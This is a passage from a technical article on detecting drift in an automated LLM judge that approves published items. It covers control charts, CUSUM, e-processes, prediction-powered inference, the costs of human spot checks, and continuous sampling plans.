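With 173 checks, the chart takes 2.7 weeks on average to show drift, but the wait varies widely. There is a 10% chance that the chart will still show nothing after five weeks. With 865 checks, it nearly always shows the drift in the first week.

Doubling the checks from 86 to 173 seems to speed up detection only slightly, but it makes false alarms about four times rarer. Limits on small samples behave unevenly because counts of bad items are whole numbers, so the team has to round a limit of 6.2 up to 7. False alarms are also more common than they would be if the counts followed a normal curve, in which case an ordinary week would exceed the upper three-sigma limit once in about 740 weeks. Small counts have a longer upper tail, so even the chart with 865 checks gives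 a false alarm more than twice as often as that.

The chart also depends on a good estimate of the ordinary rate. Finding four bad items in one week of 346 checks is consistent with an ordinary rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.9%. If the true rate is 1.73% but the team sets its limit for 1.16%, the chart with 173 checks gives a false alarm every 31 weeks instead of every 235. A team should therefore combine several weeks of checks before it sets a limit, and set a new one after any deliberate change to the judge or the reviewers' guidelines.

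Very large samples can make the limit too tight. A publisher that checks 20,000 items a week would have a limit of 1.38%, only 0.23 percentage points above the ordinary rate. The formula assumes that the true rate is the same every ordinary week, but a few difficult topics could easily push the rate past that limit. Such a publisher can instead base its limits on how much its weekly rates have varied in the past. Netflix's band for agreement between its judge and human raters likewise depends on knowing how much agreement varies when nothing is wrong.

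The p-chart tests each week separately. Suppose the reviewers make 173 checks a week and find six bad items in each of three consecutive weeks. The chart does not signal a change, although 18 bad items in 519 checks would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such periods.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one check to the next. E. S. Page published it in 1954. The team chooses two rates in advance, the ordinary one and a higher one that it wants to detect. Here they are 1.2% and 3.4%, the rounded escape rates before and after the drop. Each check then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable its result is at the higher rate than at the ordinary one:

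bad item: ln(3.4% ÷ 1.2%) = +1.041

good item: ln(96.6% ÷ 98.8%) = −0.0225

The chart adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) gives the rule as:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

An alarm follows when the total reaches a chosen limit, h. Here are ten checks, two of which find bad items:

| Check | Result | Calculation | Total |
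|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0 − 0.023, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | good | 0 − 0.023, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | bad | 0 + 1.041 | 1.041 |
| 4 | good | 1.041 − 0.023 | 1.019 |
| 5 | good | 1.019 − 0.023 | 0.996 |
| 6 | good | 0.996 − 0.023 | 0.974 |
| 7 | bad | 0.974 + 1.041 | 2.015 |
| 8 | good | 2.015 − 0.023 | 1.993 |
| 9 | good | 1.993 − 0.023 | 1.970 |
| 10 | good | 1.970 − 0.023 | 1.948 |

Two bad items in ten checks would be unusual even after the drop, when reviewers find about one in 29. One bad item raises the total as much as 46 good items lower it, so the total tends to climb when more than about 2.1% of items are bad and to fall back towards zero when fewer are. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses an equivalent version that may be easier to explain to reviewers. It adds one point for each bad item and subtracts a constant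 at every check, which for the publisher is 0.0212.

The limit determines the average run length, which is the average number of checks before a false alarm. Teams can find a suitable limit by simulation or with an approximation formula. Because the total moves in steps, they generally can't get exactly the average run length they want. The 2012 paper therefore chose limits that gave the smallest achievable average run length above 500 checks.

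At 173 checks a week, a limit of 5.4 gives the publisher a false alarm about every 230 weeks, nearly the same as the p-chart. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM then detects the rise to 3.39% after about 350 checks, or two weeks, compared with 2.7 weeks for the p-chart. Its advantage is greater for smaller changes. If the escape rate doubles to 2.3%, the CUSUM needs about 1,000 checks, or just under six weeks, while the p-chart needs more than nine weeks. In the example with six bad items a week, the CUSUM would raise an alarm by the third week.

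The CUSUM suits small, lasting changes because every week's excess counts towards the alarm. Its total can't fall below zero, so a year of good results doesn't delay a later alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, cite a classical result that when both rates are known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM. The p-chart can catch a large, sudden failure within a week. If 20% of items turned bad, a weekly sample of 173 would contain about 35 of them, which would almost certainly raise an alarm that week.

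Hospitals face a similar problem when they monitor the results of operations. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a CUSUM that tests whether a hospital's failure rate has risen from some patient onwards. A risk-adjusted version lets the expected chance of failure vary by patient, so a run of very ill patients doesn't by itself suggest that care has worsened. A publisher could similarly give a difficult category of items a higher expected escape rate. An increase in difficult items would then be less likely to cause an alarm, but an increase in errors within the category would still cause one.

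### E-processes

The p-chart and the CUSUM will both eventually give a false alarm. An e-process can keep the chance of ever giving one below a fixed limit.

For the publisher, the e-process is a running product that starts at 1. It uses the same two rates as the CUSUM, but multiplies probability ratios instead of adding their logarithms. A bad item multiplies the product by 3.4% ÷ 1.2%, or 2.83, and a good one by 96.6% ÷ 98.8%, or 0.978. If the escape rate really is 1.2%, the average multiplier is:

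1.2% × (3.4% ÷ 1.2%) + 98.8% × (96.6% ÷ 98.8%) = 3.4% + 96.6% = 1

The product is like a gambler's money in a fair game, where no rule for when to stop can raise the expected amount above the starting amount. An e-process is any score that is never negative and whose expected value, as long as nothing has changed, is at most 1 under every stopping rule.

Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee about false alarms:

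chance that the product ever reaches 1 ÷ α ≤ α

If a team stops when the product first reaches 20, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the team looks after every item for ten years. If the chance were higher, the expected value at stopping would be above 5% × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. In Molitor and colleagues' simulations, the false alarm rate of tests built this way stayed below 5%, compared with 35% for the conventional test.

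The guarantee also holds if the ordinary rate is below 1.2%, because the average multiplier is then less than 1, but it fails if the rate is higher. A team should therefore choose a figure at the upper end of the range its past checks support.

After the rate rises to 3.4%, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of 0.0137 per check:

3.4% × 1.041 − 96.6% × 0.0225 = 0.0137

If the change comes at the start, the product takes ln 20 ÷ 0.0137, or about 220 checks, to reach 20. The average wait is closer to 250 checks, because the product rises in jumps and usually ends up somewhat above 20.

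Sequential methods can need fewer observations than a fixed sample. Ramdas and Wang compare the two for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with error rates of 5% in both directions. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. Abraham Wald's sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios from each toss and stops when the product reaches 20 or one-twentieth. It needs an average of 138 tosses for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one. The saving shrinks if the coin's true probability of heads lies between the two hypotheses. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the sequential test takes about 235 tosses on average.

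Methods that stay valid under repeated looks are less sensitive, however. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey that asked 18,021 people about asylum seekers. At the end of the survey, conventional intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while intervals that allow continuous monitoring excluded it for 20. A team that looks only once would do better with a conventional test.

The choice of the higher rate also affects which rises the product can detect. Like the CUSUM, the product tends to grow only if more than 2.1% of items are bad, so a rise from 1.2% to 2% could go undetected indefinitely. A team can instead run three products with different higher rates, such as 2%, 3.4% and 6%, and take their average, which is also an e-process. In the worst case, one product must reach 60 on its own to bring the average to 20, which adds about 80 checks to the wait if the rate rises to 3.4%.

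### Long quiet periods and restarts

In a plain e-process, the product can fall arbitrarily close to zero. While the escape rate is 1.2%, the logarithm of the product falls by an average of 0.0098 per check. After 20 weeks of 173 checks at that rate, the product is typically around 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the escape rate then rises to 3.4%, the product takes about 2,700 checks, or nearly 16 weeks, to reach 20. Each check before the rise adds about 0.7 of a check to this delay.

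Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process at every check. Whenever the change comes, one of them starts at that moment, with no losses to recover. They combine the processes into an e-detector, either by adding them all up or by taking the largest. Neither version requires storing every process separately. With L as the latest multiplier, 2.83 or 0.978, the updates are:

sum: new value = L × (old value + 1)

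largest: new value = L × max(old value, 1)

With likelihood ratios like these, the version that takes the largest value is the CUSUM, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and the restart from 1 into the floor at zero. The version that uses the sum is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, another long-established method.

Restarting changes the guarantee. A false alarm will usually come eventually, but with a limit of 1 ÷ α, the average number of checks before one (the average run length) is at least 1 ÷ α. The team starts one process per check, and each process has an expected value of at most 1 when the team stops, so the expected sum at stopping is at most the expected number of checks. An alarm requires a sum of at least 1 ÷ α, so the average run length must be at least 1 ÷ α.

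A limit of 20 would guarantee only 20 checks between false alarms, so e-detectors need much higher limits. To guarantee 40,000 checks, about 230 weeks, the limit must be 40,000. On the CUSUM's logarithmic scale that is 10.6, almost twice the 5.4 that the approximation gave for the same run length. The delay in detecting the judge's drop would also double, to about 720 checks. The higher limit is useful when a team can't model its ordinary results well enough to calculate a lower one. In that case, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum, which reaches any given limit no later than the largest value does.

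Their approach also works for results other than pass or fail. They applied it to the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that it never exceeded 80 points. They set the alarm limit to guarantee at least 1,000 games between false alarms. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The method would also work for reviewers' scores on a five-point scale, without any assumption about how often reviewers give each score.

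A team can also use restarts and keep the 5% guarantee for the whole life of the monitor if, as Shin and colleagues point out, the processes start with smaller amounts that add up to no more than 1. Suppose the publisher starts a new product each week, at 1/2 in week 1, 1/6 in week 2, 1/12 in week 3, and 1 ÷ (w × (w + 1)) in week w. The alarm still comes when the sum of all the products reaches 20. The product for week 21 starts at 1/462. If the escape rate rises after 20 quiet weeks, that product brings the sum to 20 within about 700 checks, or four weeks. After 200 quiet weeks, the wait is just under six weeks. The delay still grows with time, but far more slowly than with a plain e-process.

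For routine monitoring, a CUSUM is probably better for most publishers, because a false alarm every four years does little harm and the detection delay doesn't grow. The lifetime guarantee makes more sense if an alarm triggers something disruptive, such as shutting down automatic publication.

### Adding cheap scores to a few human labels

All these methods can be slow because they depend on human checks. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can supplement those checks with automatic scores that take little effort to collect. Because the judge gave every published item the same verdict, the scores must come from another source, such as a second model.

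Suppose the second model flags 60% of the publisher's 200 bad items and 2% of its 17,100 good ones. It therefore flags 462 items, or 2.67% of the output. Reviewers check 346 items at random and find 4 bad ones, while the second model flagged 9 of the same 346. The estimate is:

η × (share flagged among unchecked items) + (share found bad by reviewers) − η × (share flagged among checked items)

The weight of the second model's flags is η ≥ 0, as in PPI++. With η = 1, the estimate is 2.67% + 1.16% − 2.60%, or 1.23%. Because the checked items are a random sample, the two terms with η cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor.

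A poor choice of η can still make the estimate less precise. For this second model, η = 1 gives a standard error of 0.84 percentage points, worse than the 0.57 from the human checks alone. With n checked and N unchecked items, the best value is:

η = covariance of flags and reviewers' verdicts ÷ [ (1 + n ÷ N) × variance of flags ]

Here that is about 0.25, and the standard error falls to 0.53 points. This is equivalent to adding about 17% more human checks, which may or may not justify running a second model on everything. The gain is small because false flags outnumber correct ones by almost three to one.

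Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turned this estimate into an alarm. Before deployment, the team calculates an upper bound on the ordinary error rate. During deployment, it calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, using a confidence sequence that stays valid under repeated looks. The alarm rule is:

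lower bound on the average so far > upper bound on the ordinary rate + tolerance

The tolerance is the increase in the average error rate that the team will accept. If the average error rate never exceeds the ordinary rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. This holds however inaccurate the automatic scores are, as long as the team has at least one labelled item at each step and chooses η using only earlier data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues estimate η from the previous 60 steps.

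They tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step included one question with a known answer and 15 that a second language model labelled. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and by step 280 the average error rate had passed the acceptable limit. The method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the known answers. In a separate test without a change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

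The alarm came earlier when the second model was better. On average, it came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest model, a small Qwen. When η was fixed at 1, the alarm with the weakest model came at step 528, so the cheap labels barely helped. In an image-classification test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with cheap labels and about step 800 without them. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

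These gains are real but modest. The main experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is higher than many publishers would accept. Cheap scores also widen the range of possible values for each estimate from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], and the confidence sequence has to allow for this. According to the delay analysis by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, cheap scores speed up the alarm only when they reduce the variance enough to outweigh the effect of the wider range.

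The method's use of the average since the start causes the same difficulty as a long quiet period does for a plain e-process. Suppose the publisher accepts an increase of one percentage point, and its escape rate rises from 1.16% to 3.39% after 20 ordinary weeks. The average since the start wouldn't pass the 2.16% limit for another 16 weeks, even if reviewers checked every item. The method suits a team that cares about average performance since launch, but a team that wants to know whether the judge changed last week needs restarts.

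*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines automated scores with human labels and starts a new confidence sequence at each step. In a test on a deployed prediction model with an artificial abrupt change, this method found the change accurately, while the same procedure with only the human labels found no change.

### When the cheap score misses the same errors

Suppose the publisher's judge begins to miss another 400 bad items a week, which nearly triples the escape rate. Suppose also that the second model fails to recognise these items and flags them no more often than good ones. It now flags 470 of 17,700 published items, or 2.66%, compared with 2.67% before the change, so its scores don't reveal the rise in the escape rate.

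Random human checks still reveal the rise, because reviewers find more bad items in their sample and the correction adds them to the estimate. The limit on false alarms still holds. But the alarm takes about as long as it would with human labels alone, so a team that cut its checks expecting the second model to help would detect the change later than before. This seems most likely if the judge and the second model come from the same family.

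Without human labels, nothing would correct the error. Methods that use only automated scores rely on assumptions about how often those scores miss errors, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues note that such assumptions are hard to check. Having people review only flagged items would also miss most of the new errors. The monitor in *Who Drifted* can increase its sampling once evidence of a decline has accumulated, instead of relying on the automated score to decide which items to check.

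That study also tested a drop in quality that affected only one topic, on a criterion where the cheap judge could not detect the drop. A stronger judge, rather than people, provided the more reliable labels. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this drop, even when the stronger judge graded 30% of the items, but a monitor that followed each topic separately did.

Pooling can hide such a change. Suppose the publisher's output consists of ten equal categories, and the judge lets through 40 more bad items a week, all in one category. The escape rate there rises from 1.16% to 3.39%, but the overall rate only reaches 1.38%. This is below the 2.1% at which the pooled e-process starts to grow, so more checks spread across all the categories wouldn't help.

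If each category had its own e-process, the one for the affected category would grow. With ten categories, the limit for each e-process must rise from 20 to 200 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the alarm then takes about 420 checks within the affected category. At 173 checks a week, spread evenly over the categories, that is about 24 weeks.

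## The cost of finding errors after publication

After the judge's catch rate drops, the gate keeps publishing whatever the judge approves until an alarm is triggered. During that time, reviewers who sample 1% of published items find and withdraw about 6 of the 600 bad items published each week, while the remaining roughly 594 stay up.

At that rate, an alarm takes two to three weeks. In 2.5 weeks the gate publishes 1,500 bad items, 1,000 more than it would have without the fault, and reviewers remove about 15 of them. If nobody had been checking and the fault had lasted six months, it would have added 10,400 bad items. Repairing the judge soon after the alarm therefore spares readers about 9,400 bad items. Spot checks protect readers mainly by leading to that repair, because reviewers remove so few bad items themselves.

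Even the 15 removals may come too late to help much. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the US Capitol riot, found that half of the posts removed in an ordinary period were last seen within 21 hours of publication. Posts gained engagement and lost readers' interest much faster than that. *Automated Transparency* (2024) analysed the reports that platforms file in a European Union database when they act against content. For content posted after the database opened in September 2023, platforms took an average of 3.9 days to act. This average leaves out anything they had not yet found, so the full delay is probably longer. Removal in the first week still helps for product descriptions that people look up over many months, because most of their readers come later.

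### How many checks are worth paying for

More checks cost more but shorten the wait for an alarm. The following model weighs one against the other. It is a rough calculation made for the worked example, not a published formula, and its letters are separate from those used earlier:

- The publisher makes n checks a week, at a cost of r each.
- An alarm takes D checks after a drift begins, so the wait is D ÷ n weeks.
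- Drifts begin h times a week on average.
- Each drift adds b bad items a week, and each of those does harm worth c.

One drift lets out b × D ÷ n extra bad items before the alarm. The weekly cost is therefore:

weekly cost = r × n + h × b × c × D ÷ n

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which means r = h × b × c × D ÷ n², or:

n = √( h × b × c × D ÷ r )

Suppose a check costs $2 (four minutes at $30 an hour), a drift begins every 26 weeks, and each drift adds 400 bad items a week that do $20 of harm each. If it takes 220 checks to raise an alarm, the total cost is lowest at about 184 checks a week, or 1.1% of published items. The checks and the harm from late alarms then cost $368 a week each, since the two are always equal when their total is lowest.

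| Sampling rate | Checks a week | Cost of checks | Harm from late alarms | Total a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86 | $172 | $787 | $959 |
| 1% | 173 | $346 | $391 | $737 |
| 2% | 346 | $692 | $196 | $888 |
| 5% | 865 | $1,730 | $78 | $1,808 |
| 10% | 1,730 | $3,460 | $39 | $3,499 |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. Doubling or halving the best number of checks raises the total by only 25%, so a publisher who misjudges the harm c by a factor of four pays 25% more than necessary. This is reassuring because nobody knows c very precisely.

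The figure of 220 checks is optimistic because it assumes an e-process and a change at the very start. The CUSUM needs 350, which raises the best number of checks to 232 a week. Smaller drifts call for more checks. If the escape rate doubles instead of tripling, only 200 extra bad items get out each week, but the CUSUM needs about 1,000 checks to detect the change. At 173 checks a week, readers would get about 1,160 extra bad items before the alarm, compared with 810 if the rate triples. The smaller fault does more harm because it lasts longer, and the best number of checks for it is 277 a week.

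Automated checks may lower r by less than their price suggests. Choi and colleagues work out when a judge corrected with human labels costs less than direct human checks of the same precision, counting the price of both the verdicts and the labels. The relative price enters their formula under a square root, so a verdict that costs a hundredth as much as a human check weighs about a tenth as much in the comparison.

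### What the model leaves out

If the team needs a week to fix the judge after an alarm, each drift adds another 400 bad items, or $8,000 of harm, which averages $308 a week. This nearly doubles the harm from drift, but it doesn't change the best number of checks, because the added harm is the same however fast the alarm came. Going back to the previous judge during the repair, or pausing publication, would avoid most of the added harm.

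False alarms also cost money. The CUSUM raises so few that investigating them at $2,000 each adds only 5 cents to the price of a check. A team that treats five bad items in 173 as an alarm would spend about $105 a week investigating false alarms.

The model assigns the same harm to every bad item, although harm usually grows with the number of people who see an item. It also averages harm across errors. A mean of $20 could come from 10,000 errors that each cost $20, or from 9,999 harmless errors and one wrong medicine dose that causes $200,000 of harm that no correction can undo. A publisher of medical advice shouldn't set its sampling rate from the mean.

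If the harm per item rises a hundredfold, to $2,000, the best number of checks under the model rises tenfold, to about 1,840 a week. But the model includes only the extra bad items caused by drift. The 200 bad items published in an ordinary week would do $400,000 of harm, and checking a tenth of the output after publication would barely reduce that. At this level of harm, the publisher should check items before publishing them.

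### Checking before readers see the item

Reviewing all 17,300 approved items before publication would cost $34,600 a week and take about 29 full-time reviewers. If they missed nothing, they would stop 200 bad items, at a cost of $173 for each one stopped. Full review is therefore too expensive when a bad item does $20 of harm, but clearly worthwhile when it does $2,000.

The same comparison applies to single items. A review is worth its price if the chance that the item is bad, multiplied by the harm, exceeds that price. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) applies this rule to a model's confidence scores. If a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong acceptance (for example, $2 and $20), the system accepts answers that score at least 90% and sends the rest to a person. The rule can be very sensitive to small changes in the scores. In one test on mathematics problems, an adjustment to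 a Qwen model's scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. With such a threshold, a trivial change to the judge could send a publisher's whole output to review.

Full review can work well where people are available to do it. Several language editions of Wikipedia use FlaggedRevs, a system for reviewing edits before they appear. Tran (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, examined 17 large editions and found the system very effective at keeping low-quality edits from becoming visible. The system may have discouraged users without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most. However, Wikipedia's reviewers are members of its community, so the study provides little evidence about whether a company could afford to pay for the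 same work.

Holding only the sampled items until a reviewer has read them delays 1% of the output and requires no additional checks. It protects very few readers, since it stops only about 2 bad items in an ordinary week and 6 after the drop, but there is little reason not to do it unless the items are urgent.

Holding the riskiest items stops more errors for the same money. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared two ways of picking 5% of a model's answers for review: a judge's stated confidence and a small classifier trained on a model's internal signals. The classifier found more errors in all six combinations of model and dataset. The share of wrong answers among those not reviewed was 0.38 to 2.01 percentage points lower with the classifier than with stated confidence. At 10% review, the classifier's advantage was statistically clear in only four of the six combinations, and the comparison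 depends on how strong the judge is.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should consider how much an error matters, whether their intervention would help, and what the review costs, as well as the risk that an answer is wrong. In its benchmark, with 20% of answers reviewed, ranking answers this way limited exposure to wrong answers almost exactly as well as ranking by risk alone. It did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

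Choosing which items to review by expected readership may be simpler. The Facebook study suggests manually reviewing the few posts predicted to go viral, before they gain much engagement. If 1% of the publisher's items drew half of all views, reviewing those 173 items before release would cost $346 a week and could prevent up to half of readers' encounters with bad items. The publisher would still need a separate random sample to measure the escape rate. Where a replacement is easy to generate, the gate can also drop doubtful items without human review, as Netflix does.

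Delaying every item briefly requires no extra checks. If each item waits a week, the publisher can stop the latest week's items when the alarm comes, which cuts the extra bad items that reach readers from 1,000 to 600. A two-day delay would stop only about 114 of them. To stop them all, the delay would have to be as long as the wait for the alarm. A two-week delay may be acceptable for product descriptions but not for football reports.

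The publisher could instead show each new item to 5% of readers for its first week. An alarm after 2.5 weeks would then catch 400 of the extra bad items when only a few people had seen them. This protects readers almost as well as a full week's delay, and some readers still get the item at once. The Facebook study similarly proposes recommending new posts more slowly to give moderators more time, though this would also slow the spread of good posts.

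A publisher that changes its own judge can first try the new version on 5% of its items. If the new version caught only 70% of bad items, it would let through 20 extra bad items a week instead of 400. With all 173 checks on the trial items, the CUSUM would still take about two weeks to detect the drop, but only 40 extra bad items would be published. Moving every check to the trial would leave the other items unchecked, so a careful team would add checks instead. A trial doesn't help when a provider changes the model without notice.

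### Rechecking items after an alarm

After the judge is repaired, the bad items from the 2.5-week wait are still public, among 44,250 published items. Having reviewers read them all would cost $88,500. The publisher can instead run the repaired judge over them first and have reviewers read only what it rejects. If the judge is back to its old performance, it should reject the 1,000 extra bad items it let through before the repair, but it may also reject up to 5% of the good ones, or about 2,100. Reviewers would then read about 3,100 items for roughly $6,300. The 500 bad items that the judge would have missed even at its old performance would stay public.

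The automated part of finding errors is cheap. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries. The system's team used Qwen3.6-27B to judge 1,248 stored records again, which took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor and gave 10 unreadable verdicts. At the same speed, the publisher's 44,250 items would take about 30 hours. The paper puts the cost of one pass at $0.10 with Qwen, which the team ran itself, and $30 with Claude Opus. The two models gave the same verdict on 95.5% of the records that both could judge.

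Agreement between models is weak evidence that both are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper, faster judges of a different kind made mistakes in the same places as language models. The publisher should therefore also have people read a random sample of the items that pass the recheck.

A recheck is possible only if the system kept the right records for every published item, including those that nobody sampled:

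- The exact text, with any source material the judge saw, so that another judge can grade the same input.
- The same model version, prompt version and date that a spot-check record includes, plus the judge's settings.
- The judge's score and reasons, so that reviewers can start with the narrowest approvals. If a provider withdraws the old model, these are also the only remaining evidence of how it judged.
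- Where the item appeared and how many people saw it, so that the team can correct the most-read errors first.

If the records show no change of version, the team has to estimate when the trouble began. A reasonable estimate is the last check at which the CUSUM's total was zero. *MIL-STD-1916*, an American military standard, has a simpler rule for factories. If inspectors find a critical defect while sampling, they must inspect everything made since the last good unit they found. That rule would not work for the publisher because more than 96% of checks still find a good item after the drop, so the latest good one shows almost nothing about when the judge changed.

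### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The engineer Harold Dodge published a plan in 1943, in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, that adjusts the amount of checking automatically. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, describes its purpose as holding the share of defective units in accepted product down to a chosen low figure. Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, give the steps:

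1. Check every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction f, chosen so that the sample is unbiased.
3. If a checked item is bad, return at once to checking every item.
4. Correct or replace every bad item found.

Let e be the escape rate before inspection. Full checking lasts longer when e is high, because reviewers take longer to find i good items in a row. On average it lasts:

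[ 1 − (1 − e)^i ] ÷ [ e × (1 − e)^i ] items

While reviewers are sampling, they find a bad item once in every 1 ÷ e checks, and 1 ÷ (f × e) items go by in that time. Dividing the items checked in both phases by all the items that pass gives the average share checked:

f ÷ [ f + (1 − f) × (1 − e)^i ]

The table applies the plan to the publisher, with i = 100 and f = 5%.

| | Ordinary week | After the drop |
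|---|---|---|
| Bad share of approved items | 1.16% | 3.39% |
| Average length of full checking | 190 items | 900 items |
| Average length of sampling | 1,730 items | 590 items |
| Average share checked | 14% | 62% |
| Checks a week | 2,500 | 11,000 |
| Bad share after inspection | 0.99% | 1.28% |

The share of items that are still bad after inspection is called the average outgoing quality. It rises only slightly when the judge gets much worse, because reviewers check far more items. Its highest value at any steady rate of bad items is the average outgoing quality limit. Here the limit is 1.5%, reached when about 2.5% of approved items are bad. Above that rate, the extra checking lowers the average outgoing quality. These are long-run averages, but Mayureesawan found in simulations that the formulas were very good approximations for runs of 2,000 items or more, and the publisher approves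 that many in a day.

This protection costs $5,000 in an ordinary week and $22,000 after the drop, and the publisher would need reviewers ready for four times their normal workload. A limit of 1% would cost even more. One suitable pair in Shankar and Mohapatra's tables, i = 221 with f = 1.76%, would require checking 19% of the publisher's output in an ordinary week.

Dodge's limit also depends on inspectors stopping the bad items they find. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Laboratories, has the inspector reject them or set them aside for correction. If the publisher's items are already public, readers see the full bad share of 3.39%, no matter how many items its reviewers check. The plan can still work if the publisher holds items back during full checking and publishes immediately only during sampling. Readers would then see a bad share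 of 1.04% in ordinary weeks and 1.34% after the drop, and the limit would rise only slightly, from 1.5% to 1.58%.

The plan also assumes statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability that an item is defective, with each item independent of the others. Judge drift breaks the first condition, and a batch of items on the same difficult topic breaks the second. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit exists even without control, but it is a different one. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives it as:

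(1 − f) ÷ (1 + i × f)

For the publisher that is 15.8%, ten times the ordinary limit. Errors would reach that level only if items were good during full checking and bad during sampling, as if made by what one statistician called an "evil demon". Drift doesn't follow the checking schedule in this way. A more realistic measure, which Hryniewicz also describes, assumes that quality jumps to a worse level and stays there. By that formula, a jump of any size would let through at most about 17 more unchecked bad items than the 1.5% limit allows, compared with the hundreds that escape while a CUSUM accumulates evidence at a 1% sampling rate.

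The plan limits the damage so well because it reacts to a single bad item, but this also means the publisher would return to full checking about nine times in an ordinary week. A later version, CSP-2, returns to full checking only if a second bad item appears soon after the first, usually within the next i checks. It would reduce the share checked to 9% in an ordinary week and 46% after the drop. Hryniewicz notes that CSP-2 gives too little protection against sudden deterioration, so Dodge and a colleague added a third version, in which inspectors also check the four items that follow the first bad one.

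Delays in review weaken all these versions. Dodge's inspector checks a unit as it comes off the line and changes the checking rate immediately. If the publisher's reviewers work a day behind, another 86 bad items appear after the drop before anyone can react. Reviewers can also restart full checking by wrongly flagging a single good item. If they catch 90% of bad items and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, the average share checked in an ordinary week rises from 14% to 29%.

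One rule in *MIL-STD-1916* would suit even a publisher that rejected the rest of the plan. The standard allows sampling only while all units have the same configuration and conditions are stable, and otherwise requires a return to full inspection. After a change to the model version or prompt, the publisher would therefore hold and check every approved item until 100 in a row were good. This takes about 190 items and costs $380 if the new judge is as good as the old one. If its catch rate has fallen to 70%, the run takes about 900 items on average, which gives the publisher good reason to suspect the new judge before its mistakes reach readers.

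## Experiments that change the judge or the content

A publisher knows to take extra care when it switches to a new judge, but if it rents the judge, the judge may change without the publisher knowing. Even an unchanged judge can do worse on new material. Researchers have deliberately created both situations by replacing or re-prompting a judge while keeping the items fixed, or by changing the items while keeping the judge fixed. Because they know what changed and when, they can measure whether a monitor detects the change and attributes it to the right cause.

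### Comparing one version with the next

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave early evidence that a hosted model can change a great deal while keeping the same name. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, but the June version of GPT-4 mostly gave only an answer.

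Half the numbers were prime. The June GPT-4 classified about 99% of all the numbers as composite, so it was right about nearly every composite number but only about 2% of the primes. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only composite numbers. Similarly, if a publisher tests its judge only on good items, a judge that approves everything will get a perfect score.

OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated releases, so the study doesn't show an unannounced change. Other tests from the same period found less change. *ChatLog* (2023) put the same questions to ChatGPT daily and monthly, and Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts it reported were below 5%.

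*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested models as judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with the 4-billion version raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on a set of deliberately misleading answers, and by less on a set of human votes. These two gains were the only statistically reliable differences in 18 comparisons between neighbouring models. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

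Two judges that each choose correctly 86% of the time could still disagree on as many as 28% of the items, because each could be wrong about a different 14%. The study reports accuracy but not the share of verdicts that changed, so readers can't tell whether the newer MiniMax releases made the same mistakes as the older ones. If a publisher's judge began to miss new kinds of bad content and catch kinds it used to miss, different bad items would get through even if the overall rate stayed the same.

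### How anchors separate the judge from the system

*Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, begins with a team that monitors an AI product. A cheap judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores a random sample of them, and an e-process raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen. The alarm is ambiguous because scores also fall if the stronger judge becomes harsher while the product stays the same.

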